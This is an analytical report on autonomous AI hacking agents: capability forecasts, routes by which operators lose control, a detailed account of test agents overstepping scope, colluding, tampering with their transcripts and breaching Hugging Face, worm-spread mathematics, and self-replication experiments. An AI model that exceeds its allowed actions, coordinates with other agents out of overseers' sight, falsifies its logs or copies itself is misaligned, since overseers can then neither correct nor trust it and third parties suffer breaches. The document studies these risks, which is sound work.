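Neither "The Last Ones" nor "Zero Energy" tests the decision that Dubber and Lazar thought AI was worst at. AISI set the goal, and each exercise ended once the agent had control. A real attacker would then have to decide what to do with the network.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) claims that a leading model can now carry out the full kill chain against a real network. But Booz Allen's own version of the kill chain has seven steps and typically ends with control of the network, so the claim doesn't cover the decision either. The company is an American defence contractor, and it uses these findings to urge the United States to speed up work on AI for cyber attack and defence.

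In another Booz Allen test, agents met every objective in eight scenarios in an isolated industrial laboratory, as Townsend reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026). They found their way around unfamiliar systems, changed approach when something blocked them, and moved machinery. In one case an agent got from a compromised outer machine to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. This is much closer to attacking a waterworks than stealing an administrator's password is, but the test took place in a contractor's laboratory, not a working plant with engineers on duty.

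People gave the agents in these tests their objectives. Choosing when to disrupt an election, as in Dubber and Lazar's example, takes political judgement, which hacking tests don't measure. But this gap matters less for catastrophic risk than Dubber and Lazar suggest, because a government that wants a blackout can choose the power company and the date itself. An agent that can carry out the rest of the attack is dangerous enough without political judgement.

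### How fast the agents are improving

AISI tracks progress with time horizons. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to complete it, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a chosen success rate, here 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a cyber time horizon of 16 minutes, so AISI would expect it to succeed four times out of five on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. The model itself might take more or less time.

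The tasks are self-contained hacking exercises. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. It fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models available at each date to calculate the doubling time, which is the number of months the time horizon takes to double.

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. METR's data on software tasks, which overlap with hacking, gave a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

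AISI's exercises are almost too easy to measure the newest models' abilities. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. When AISI removes the limit, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a time horizon. AISI can therefore show that models improved very quickly up to that point, but not how much longer a task would have to be before they began to fail.

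### When a HACCA might arrive

The researchers who coined the term HACCA used time horizons to estimate when such an agent might become feasible. As a rough benchmark, they chose a task that takes a human expert a month, or about 192 working hours, and that the agent completes 50 per cent of the time. They estimated the wait by multiplying the time horizon's doubling time by the number of doublings needed, which is log₂(192 ÷ current time horizon in hours).

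The estimated range of 2028 to 2030 comes from two calculations of when AI agents would reach a time horizon of 192 hours. The first is for software skills and starts from GPT-5.2, which had a time horizon of 6 hours and 34 minutes in December 2025. Getting from there to 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, which at seven months each gives late 2028. The second is for cyber skills and starts from an AISI figure of 1 hour and 20 minutes in about mid-2025. That requires 7.2 doublings, which at eight months each gives spring 2030.

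Both doubling times now look too long. The table shows the same calculation with more recent estimates, and adds a harder benchmark that the researchers also considered, a six-month task.

| Starting point | Doubling time | One-month tasks | Six-month tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min in December 2025 | 7 months (original forecast) | Late 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Software, same start | 4.2 months | Late summer 2027 | Summer 2028 |
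| Cyber, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 8 months (original forecast) | Spring 2030 | Early 2032 |
| Cyber, same start | 4.7 months | Spring 2028 | Spring 2029 |

On the easier benchmark, the faster rates bring the range forward to 2027 or 2028. These dates are approximate because the later doubling times come from results at 80 per cent reliability, while the starting points come from results at 50 per cent. Within months, progress was already outpacing the original cyber forecast. At one doubling every eight months, the time horizon would not have reached 12 hours until the summer of 2027, but Mythos Preview was solving all six exercises of 8 to 12 hours by May 2026. This is thin evidence, but it suggests an earlier date.

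Requiring greater reliability pushes the date back again. If GPT-5.2 has to succeed 80 per cent of the time, its time horizon drops from more than six hours to 55 minutes. If that shorter horizon doubles every 4.2 months, it reaches month-long tasks in the summer of 2028, about a year later than in the table. The appropriate standard depends on the step. An attacker can test an exploit in private a hundred times and needs it to work only once, so the cost of each attempt matters more than the success rate. When smuggling data past a watchful security team, the attacker may get only one try.

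A month-long task is also a doubtful stand-in for a campaign. Intruders take about 11 hours on average to make their first attempt on the system that controls a network's accounts, about three days to get data out and about four to launch ransomware. Those times are close to what agents now handle in tests. But the SolarWinds operation, in which Russian spies reached American government agencies through a software supplier, lasted between 9 and 15 months. Much of the difficulty in such an operation is staying hidden, which the exercises don't measure. A HACCA must also be able to keep itself running, and it becomes feasible only when the last of the necessary abilities arrives. The earlier dates are therefore more convincing for technical hacking skill than for a complete HACCA.

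### Attacks outside the laboratory

The best-documented real campaign is an espionage operation in September 2025, which Anthropic disclosed that November. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Agents built on Claude did most of the tactical work, but people chose the targets. By Anthropic's account, they also approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and the final choice of data to steal.

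The agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, by Anthropic's estimate, but that figure overstates how much control they had, because people kept most of the decisions that gave the campaign its purpose. The operators could easily have removed the approval steps by telling the agents to proceed without asking. With that generation of models, the campaign would probably then have been much less successful, since Claude sometimes exaggerated what it had found and claimed to have passwords that did not work.

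Evidence about state campaigns in 2026 is much thinner. Booz Allen relays reports that by mid-August suspected Chinese groups had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. It describes current operations only in general terms, saying that AI can do much of an intrusion while people step in at critical decision points. This doesn't establish who decided what in this case, or whether the agents had more freedom than in 2025. The Jakarta Post lists the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department among recent targets of AI-assisted attacks, but that term can include attacks in which AI only helped write an email.

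An accident in July 2026 provides stronger evidence that agents can attack a live network without direction. OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, using vulnerabilities they had discovered themselves. No person had chosen that target. The incident matters mainly as a failure of control, but it is also strong evidence that agents can hack outside simulations.

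### The fragility objection

Sceptics can object that an agent may do well in a test and still be too brittle for a real operation, an objection Dubber and Lazar discuss themselves. Large models mishandle unusual inputs and can fail outright in unexpected situations, which an adversary will try to create. An unsupervised agent might stall, mistake harmless traffic for a target, or expose itself to a counter-attack.

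Even a small chance of error at each step can make a long attack likely to fail. Suppose that every step of a 32-step attack is equally likely to succeed, and that one failure ends the attack. An agent that finishes 30 per cent of the time must get each step right 96.3 per cent of the time, and one that finishes 60 per cent of the time needs 98.4 per cent. But at 98.4 per cent per step, a 200-step attack would succeed only about 4 per cent of the time. For a campaign of thousands of steps, no realistic improvement in accuracy would be enough, so the agent has to be able to notice its mistakes and recover from them.

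Dubber and Lazar reply that cyberspace is an easier environment for software than a battlefield. A drone has to interpret blurred images, while network traffic follows published protocols and each data packet carries labels that a program can read. They point out that WannaCry and NotPetya spread worldwide without any ability to adapt.

The reply addresses whether an agent can read the data it encounters, but the main difficulty is drawing the right conclusions from it. A packet's labels show where it came from and how to read it, but the agent still has to judge whether the server that sent it is worth attacking and whether the password inside still works. Claude's errors in the 2025 campaign were of this sort, since it read the data correctly and drew the wrong conclusions. The two worms are also weak evidence for the reply, because they had no plan to keep track of and so could spread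 without judgement.

The "Zero Energy" runs are a better answer. They lasted many hours on a network with no prepared route, and the agents had to repair their own tools and test their own guesses. They succeeded in all 12 attempts, which would be very unlikely if they could not recover from mistakes. That part of the objection was strong in 2025. It is now weak for operations that last a day or two, but nobody has shown that agents can recover this well in operations that last months.

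The part about adversaries has held up better. Defenders can set up decoy servers and plant false passwords that expose any intruder who touches them. A good decoy follows every protocol, so being able to read network traffic doesn't protect an agent from it. An agent that has only attacked undefended networks has had no practice dealing with this kind of deception.

Fragility is also only partly reassuring. It makes an agent less likely to achieve what its operators want, which gives them a reason not to rely on it. But an agent that misreads its surroundings doesn't necessarily stop. It may carry on competently against the wrong network, which could be worse for the people who depend on that network than an agent that works as intended.

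## How operators lose control of a cyber agent

On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet. Within 24 hours it had infected thousands of computers, about a tenth of those online, including some at universities, military sites and medical research centres. It was the first worm to cause widespread disruption, although Morris had not intended any.

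The American appeal court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 explained what had gone wrong. He wanted the worm to spread without attracting attention, so each copy checked whether a computer already had the worm before installing itself. Administrators could have protected their machines by making them falsely report that they had it, so he made the worm install itself one time in seven even when a machine gave that answer. He badly underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. Copies accumulated on computers until the machines slowed drastically or crashed. Morris and a friend then sent out an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the worm's traffic had clogged the network and the message arrived too late.

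Morris's worm had no goals and could not adapt, but he still lost control of it because he chose one number badly. The worm then blocked the channel he needed to correct the mistake. An AI agent can fail in the same way, and it can also fail in other ways because it makes its own decisions.

### Five routes

The HACCA report lists misalignment as the first of three routes to loss of control. The term covers problems ranging from a design flaw to an agent with its own aims. These should be treated separately because an engineer can quickly correct a wrong setting, but nobody has a reliable way to find and remove an unwanted goal in a large model.

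In a design or configuration error, the agent follows its setup, but its builders got the setup wrong. This also happens with ordinary security software. In 2010 an update to McAfee's antivirus program classed a core Windows file as a virus, which made customers' computers restart repeatedly. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured. Such mistakes can be small, as in the capture-the-flag exercise described earlier.

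A correctly configured agent can still go too far in pursuing its task. In one example from the HACCA research, an agent designed to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals. If the hospitals share a network with the military base, breaking that network may be the quickest way to finish the job. Stuxnet and NotPetya also spread beyond their targets, but only in ways that their fixed rules allowed.

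AISI has measured this tendency in simulations. In September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software or a supplier they rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the simulated systems it hit were outside the scope of the task. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. The difference doesn't prove that Astra is more willing to break rules, because the figures count completed attacks and Astra is much better at completing them. AISI separately reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of its cyber tests, about one for every six runs.

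An agent is harder to control if it has acquired a goal that its operators never gave it. Training rewards a model for results that a computer can measure, and the model may learn to pursue the measurement itself. One agent in training at OpenAI had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site, but the site's interface offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself full control of its machine, changed the timestamp and received its reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one training run. A model that has learned to treat barriers as problems to solve may continue to do so after training.

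The HACCA researchers imagine a weapons programme losing control of an agent. In 2029 American intelligence agencies are testing a prototype that can hide in a network for weeks without contacting its operators. They give it access to its own weights to see whether it can set up backup copies inside a sealed test environment. It does, then escapes into the wider classified network. Many hours later an engineer notices some odd logs. The agencies spend weeks clearing up and gradually relax. Months afterwards an unknown hacking group starts attacking cloud providers in America, China and elsewhere, using tactics that the agencies' analysts recognise. The analysts don't know how the agent reached the public internet or what goal, if any, it is pursuing.

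The scenario is fictional, and the researchers do not explain its hardest step, which is how the agent escaped a classified network with no connection to the internet. They also do not specify the agent's goal. An agent still trying to pass its survival test would behave much like one that had come to value survival for its own sake, and the operators might not learn which they had until they ordered it to stop.

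An adversary can also take control of an agent. In another of the researchers' examples, a hostile state gets into an agent's command channel and turns the agent against the infrastructure of the country that launched it. An attacker can also hide orders in a document that the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. This is possible because a language model receives its instructions and its information as the same kind of text. A cyber agent is more exposed to prompt injection than an office assistant, which mostly reads its owner's files, because the agent reads files inside an enemy's network, where the enemy can write whatever it likes.

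Agents that each work as designed can still cause harm together. The researchers imagine autonomous agents attacking overlapping networks and unintentionally causing outages across allied systems. A comparable accident happened in financial markets during the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading programs reacted to one another and drove American share prices down within minutes, before people could work out what was happening. An engineer who tested such programs one at a time could miss the danger, since it arises only when they interact.

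### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest evidence of how operators lose control comes from OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents in parallel. Each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. The instructions allowed it to use only one specified vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

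Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own technical report the same day.

Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves were in this group. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July some began leaving messages on a shared internal service. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used it, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

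On 11 July agents got into Hugging Face's servers, and about 700 took part in the attack. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined in. The agents ran commands on 41 of the company's production workers, the units that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

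METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the test would be scored. They were not trying to take Hugging Face's money or disable it. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the incident, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce a valid flag for any task. But the paper describing ExploitGym had led them to believe that a second check would disqualify any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that Hugging Face held records of other runs that would give them clues about the check. OpenAI had never put the check in place, so any of these agents could have passed by handing in its flag.

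OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents were looking for the solutions. METR's explanation fits the evidence better, because many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. A large caveat is that the investigators relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens long. The agents that read the transcripts made errors that took some time to catch, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

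The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task. METR found that they joined because they thought it would help everyone's research into cheating, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". At least one agent refused because it judged the activity malicious.

This behaviour fits more than one route. OpenAI had made configuration errors by setting impossible tasks and letting supposedly isolated agents share a service. The agents then pursued their tasks far beyond the permitted limits. Some may also have had goals beyond the task, since they volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances so that the others could learn from the result. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agents that recruited volunteers picked ones with little of their budget left and pressed some of them by arguing that they were already disqualified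 and had nothing to lose.

Interaction between the agents made the incident far more serious. METR judges that together they reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. One agent inherited its predecessor's notes and handed out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it. The agents had no way to verify who was giving these orders or on what authority. An adversary who could post on the agents' message board might also have been able to direct them, without hijacking any of them.

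### Speed and human reaction time

A fault becomes a loss of control when an agent can do intolerable damage before its operators stop it. They have to notice what the agent is doing, decide that it is wrong and act, while the agent keeps working. Chin and colleagues describe how each step can fail. Warning signs may arrive late, decision-makers may freeze or stick to a rigid rule, and an intervention may come at the wrong time or in the wrong place. A system can also fail because it has too little time to react.

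Human intruders already move much faster than defenders detect them. CrowdStrike, an American security company, put the average time from an intruder's first compromised machine to the next at about 48 minutes. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 had gone undetected for a median of 11 days.

OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator access across several parts. At that rate, they could have done this 20 times in 11 days. The table lists the agents' actions alongside the human response.

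| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another messages on a shared internal service during training | An OpenAI team saw some of the activity around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Responders investigated an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, wiped the messages and restarted cyber tests on 7 July |
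| 8 July | Set up new message boards and reached the internet | No response yet |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | No response yet from OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost their access | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the breach publicly |
| 19–20 July | Seized control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert led OpenAI to investigate and, a day later, to link its agents to the breach |

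Hugging Face, the victim, noticed before OpenAI, the operator. That is surprising, because OpenAI knew which agents it had launched and kept records of what they were doing, while Hugging Face had to start from traces left by an unknown intruder. OpenAI's alert came 11 days after the agents had reached the internet, though one might expect an operator watching its own agents to do much better than Mandiant's median, which describes victims.

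Slow detection was only part of the trouble, and faster alarms would not have helped much while the people who received them misjudged what they meant. On 27 June the monitoring worked, and responders traced the activity to the right test within the day. They understood that agents were using the service as a message board but judged that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance even after the outage in early July. OpenAI then fixed the vulnerability it had found and restarted the tests, and within about a day the agents were communicating again by another method.

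The biggest drop in attack activity came at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at once. METR could not establish why, but suspects that an unrelated process killed them, so the drop may not have resulted from anyone's decision to stop the attack.

Operators also depend on records that the agents may be able to alter. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents in its dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and that about 7 per cent had managed to make a transcript misrepresent what they had done. The cases it found were small trials, and the stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer rather than people. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding,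 because the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators contained the false entries. An agent that learns to deceive a scorer has most of the skills it would need to deceive a supervisor who relies on the same records.

Making agents wait for human approval of every action soon becomes impractical. If 700 agents each take one action a minute and a person needs 30 seconds to judge each action, approving everything would take 350 people working without a break. A team of ten would have to check a small sample, approve whole plans at a time or stop reviewing most actions. It could reserve approval for the important steps, as the operators of the 2025 espionage campaign did, but then someone has to recognise which steps are important. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff were looking at an important step and let it pass.

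Requiring human approval also makes an attack harder to keep secret. Defenders may detect any message between an agent and its operators and trace it back to the operators, so a weapon that never contacts them is harder to find and attribute. The agencies in the 2029 scenario wanted their prototype for this reason. But nobody can call off such a weapon without some other way to reach it. A government that fears automated retaliation would have one more reason to let its weapons act without human approval.

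### The negligence objection

Some experts attribute the July attack more to OpenAI's carelessness than to rogue AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News (*Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*) that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" in very lax sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to contain them. He said that no security engineer would have let such a system run, and that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, attributes the attack to negligence, not to a super-capable AI going rogue.

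Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI had also removed safeguards that would probably have made a large difference. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get. This result is encouraging, but less so at this scale. If the same reduction had applied to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about a dozen would have remained, and one agent was enough to start the board.

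Misra is also right about training, but that doesn't make the incident less worrying. The agents had instructions to use one vulnerability and nothing else, but they had learned in training that ignoring such limits could be rewarded. When the two conflicted, hundreds of agents followed their training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

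An incident can involve both negligence and loss of control, as the Morris worm did. If careless operators can lose control of an agent, the risk depends partly on how careful the operators of cyber-weapons will be.

Operators of a cyber-weapon would probably be worse placed than OpenAI to keep control of their agent. A weapons programme would deliberately train for most of the behaviour that caused OpenAI's trouble: persistence when a task looks impossible, cooperation among copies, and skill at getting round barriers. It would have to remove the safeguards that make commercial models refuse to hack. It might also want the agent to hide its activity from anyone reading the logs of the machines it has entered.

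It would do all this in secret. The public learned about the July attack because Hugging Face announced the breach and OpenAI then identified itself and let outside investigators in. Even that inquiry was limited, since OpenAI set its dates and could remove non-public information from the published version, and the investigators agreed not to assess the company's safeguards or planned remedies. An intelligence agency whose agent had broken into a foreign company would probably not identify itself at all, so other programmes could not learn from its mistake. In the 2029 scenario, the analysts recognise their own agent's tactics but cannot tell anyone.

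Intelligence agencies have some advantages over OpenAI in containing an agent. They have long handled dangerous secrets, and they can test an agent on a network with no physical connection to the internet. OpenAI's test environment had an indirect route out because some of its work needed software packages from outside. Without that route, the July attack could not have happened, however badly the agents behaved. But many governments hire contractors for their cyber operations, and the HACCA researchers expect these firms to be among the earliest adopters and to work under weaker oversight. Isolation also helps only during testing, because a cyber-weapon must eventually leave the isolated network to carry out its mission.

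*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of METR's investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and says it may be the last. The first claim is easier to defend, because the attack shows that agents can leave their assigned task in large numbers, that they can recognise this and carry on, and that a leading AI company can take more than a week to notice. Whether there will be another warning before something worse depends on abilities that the agents did not demonstrate in July.

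### Still tied to the developer's computers

The most important of these is running without the developer's machines. OpenAI's agents acted through other people's machines, but the models that directed them ran on OpenAI's own. The attack began to subside when the main coordinators stopped on 12 July, and OpenAI could end the episode permanently by shutting off the model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

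OpenAI's teams had reported by 23 July that everything running on that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. Earlier, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model had found material stored by the original agents and used it to regain administrator access to the shared service. So an attack could resume after the original agents were gone, but only because OpenAI was still running new ones.

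On Apollo Research's scale, the incident was a deviation, well short of a national emergency. It also doesn't meet Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control. For several days the agents did things that nobody had authorised and that OpenAI didn't know about, but once the company understood what was happening, regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. AISI's supply-chain result, which took place entirely in simulation, doesn't meet the definition either.

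Experts disagree about how soon an agent could escape its operators' control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September 2026 that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, says an agent might start by arranging to run on hardware rented from a cloud provider. Then, he told Gulf News, "there's no one to turn you off". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, calls this kind of spread completely unrealistic for now because very few places could host the most capable models. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems.

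## How an agent copies itself and spreads

In tests since 2025, AI models have installed working copies of themselves on other computers. These results are part of the evidence Thickstun asked for, though the models were much smaller than the ones he had in mind. How far such an agent could spread depends on how fast each copy makes new ones, how long each copy lasts and how many suitable machines it can reach. Researchers worked out the mathematics of this kind of spread for ordinary worms more than twenty years ago.

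### How ordinary worms grow

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software. Each copy picked internet addresses at random and attacked whatever it found there. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports more than 359,000 infected computers in less than 14 hours, with over 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. Microsoft had released a fix 23 days earlier. A version from the previous week had barely spread, because a programming mistake made every copy try the same addresses in the same order.

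Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, found that Code Red's growth roughly followed the logistic equation, which also describes epidemics:

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N)

Here I is the number of infected computers at time t, and dI/dt is how fast that number grows. N is the total number of computers the worm could infect. The growth rate b is the number of computers one infected computer takes over per unit of time at the start, when almost all vulnerable computers are still clean. The term 1 − I/N is the share of vulnerable computers not yet infected. As it shrinks, more of the copies' attempts hit computers that are already infected, and growth slows to zero as I approaches N.

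While I is small, the equation gives exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 ÷ b, or about 0.69 ÷ b. Staniford and colleagues estimated Code Red's b at 1.8 an hour, which means a doubling time of 23 minutes. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at about 37 minutes.

The SQL Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, by one estimate. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, and it reached at least 75,000 computers in all. It carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone caused flight cancellations and cash-machine failures.

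The published doubling times don't quite fit the equation. Moore and his co-authors estimated that each copy of Slammer infected seven machines a minute, which gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds. Their figure of 8.5 seconds is the time one copy needed to infect one more machine, but the population doubles sooner because new copies start infecting others straight away. The same calculation would give 33 minutes for Code Red instead of 23, so it may also explain most of the gap between 23 minutes and the published figure. By either method, Slammer doubled more than 200 times faster than Code Red.

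The equation describes Slammer well only at the beginning. It predicts that the worm, starting from one infected computer, would reach 90 per cent of its targets in two to three minutes. Slammer took longer because its copies clogged the networks they were using.

### Connectivity and identical software

For a worm that searches at random, b is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time multiplied by the share of addresses with a vulnerable machine. In an example from lecture slides from ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley, a copy tries 250 addresses per unit of time and 2 per cent of them are vulnerable, so b is 5.

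Each copy of Slammer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses and 75,000 vulnerable machines, so about one address in 57,000 was vulnerable. At that rate, a copy would find a vulnerable machine about every 14 seconds, or about four a minute. The measured rate was seven a minute. Part of the difference may be that 75,000 is a minimum count.

A copy can try more addresses when its host has a faster connection. The Slammer worm fit in a single packet and never waited for a reply, so only its host's connection speed limited how fast it could try new addresses. The Code Red worm was slower because it had to wait for each machine to answer.

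Identical software raises both the share of addresses that are vulnerable and N. Code Red's two outbreaks show how strongly the vulnerable share affects a worm's speed. When the worm became active again on 1 August 2001, its b had fallen from 1.8 to about 0.7 an hour, although its code was the same. Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines in the meantime, which also slowed the worm's spread to the machines that nobody had fixed.

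Firewalls, which block unwanted connections at the edge of a network, break the equation's assumption that any machine can reach any other. Two later worms of 2001 spread despite them. Code Red II aimed seven out of eight attempts at addresses close to its own, so once a single copy was behind a firewall it could spread quickly among the machines there. Nimda used at least five ways of spreading, all chosen in advance by its programmers. One was email, which many firewalls let through.

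People could do little to stop worms this fast. Many sites were filtering out Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected almost every machine it ever would.

### What an AI agent gains and what it pays

For an AI agent, N includes any machine with a weakness the agent can find for itself, not just machines with a few flaws chosen in advance. A mixture of different systems therefore protects a network less than it used to.

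Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built and tested such a worm. They ran it on an open-weight model from 2025, small enough for one data-centre graphics processor (GPU). The test network was sealed off from the internet and had 33 simulated machines: Windows and Linux servers of various ages, workstations, and small connected devices. The worm had no advance information about them. In 15 trials of seven days each, it gained administrator control of 23.1 machines on average and installed itself on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent of the network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations long.

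The worm installed a complete copy of itself, including the model, on machines with a GPU. On other machines it installed only the surrounding software, which sent queries to a model running on a machine the worm had already captured. The worm could therefore use even devices far too small to run a model. At the start of each trial, it relied on GPUs outside the network, which stood in for machines captured earlier.

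The worm also used published warnings to exploit three vulnerabilities disclosed after its model's training had ended. Slammer appeared about six months after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used. An agent that can turn a warning into an attack within days leaves defenders much less time to fix their systems.

The worm spread on a network where every machine had at least one planted weakness and no defensive software was running. Guan and colleagues also gave the model a lot of help through software that broke each attack into phases, kept notes and supplied guidance on the weakness it was facing. Single attempts still often failed, and the worm succeeded mainly because its copies kept retrying difficult machines. Defenders would notice these repeated failures more easily than a break-in that worked the first time.

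It was also very slow. Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week takes 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours on average. Growth was probably faster at first, since a network of 33 machines soon runs short of easy targets. Slammer, by comparison, spread across the internet in ten minutes.

A model's large files also slow an agent's spread. In an experiment from May 2026, a mid-sized open-weight model took up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer, and each new copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. The agent also has to find a machine with enough GPU memory, install the right software and start the model. An AI agent therefore has a larger N than an ordinary worm if it can use any machine it breaks into, but a much smaller N if every copy needs its own GPU. Its b is far lower than Slammer's in both cases.

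### Prompts that spread themselves

People also use the term "AI worm" for something different, a prompt that spreads between applications built on language models, such as email assistants. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated one in 2024. When an assistant processed a message containing the prompt, it would repeat the prompt in its own output, where the next assistant would read it.

Such an attack copies only a text prompt from one system to the next. The transfer is small, and the prompt needs no GPU of its own because each victim's AI service does the computing, so it could in principle spread far faster than a model. But it works only while those services keep following it, and a company that runs the model behind thousands of assistants can block the prompt for all of them at once. A model that has copied its own weights does not depend on any such company.

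### Earlier tests of replication

To replicate by hacking, a model has to break into a new machine and then set up a working copy of itself there. Until 2026 researchers tested these abilities separately. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reviews their results. In 2025 Pan and colleagues reported that Qwen2.5-32B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts. They had given it access to the target machine, so it did not have to break in.

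RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published the same year, divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, installing them on new hardware and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 families of tasks. Ten tries is generous, and no model had to do the tasks in sequence. AISI reported that the success rate on its own replication tests rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

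These figures measure what models can do when asked. AISI saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Other researchers did see attempts in situations designed to provoke them. When Zhang and colleagues gave models control of a computing cluster and put them under operational pressure, more than half tried to replicate. Whether a model replicates without being asked matters for an accidental escape from a company's test environment, but much less for a weapon, since its builders could order it to spread.

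### The Palisade experiment

In May 2026, Air, Volkov and their co-authors at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, published what they believe is the first test in which a model both hacked into a machine and installed a copy of itself there.

Most runs used two simulated computers: a host where the agent started and a target with a website that had one planted flaw. Researchers prompted the agent to break into the target, find login details and set up a complete working copy of the model and its software. The agent had to find the flaw itself, and nobody helped it after the prompt.

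The researchers tracked eight milestones. Four covered the break-in: finding the website, getting the login details, logging in and gaining administrator control. The other four covered the copying: finding the model's files, transferring the weights, starting the model on the target and getting an answer from it. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered.

The table shows the results for the first target. The rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

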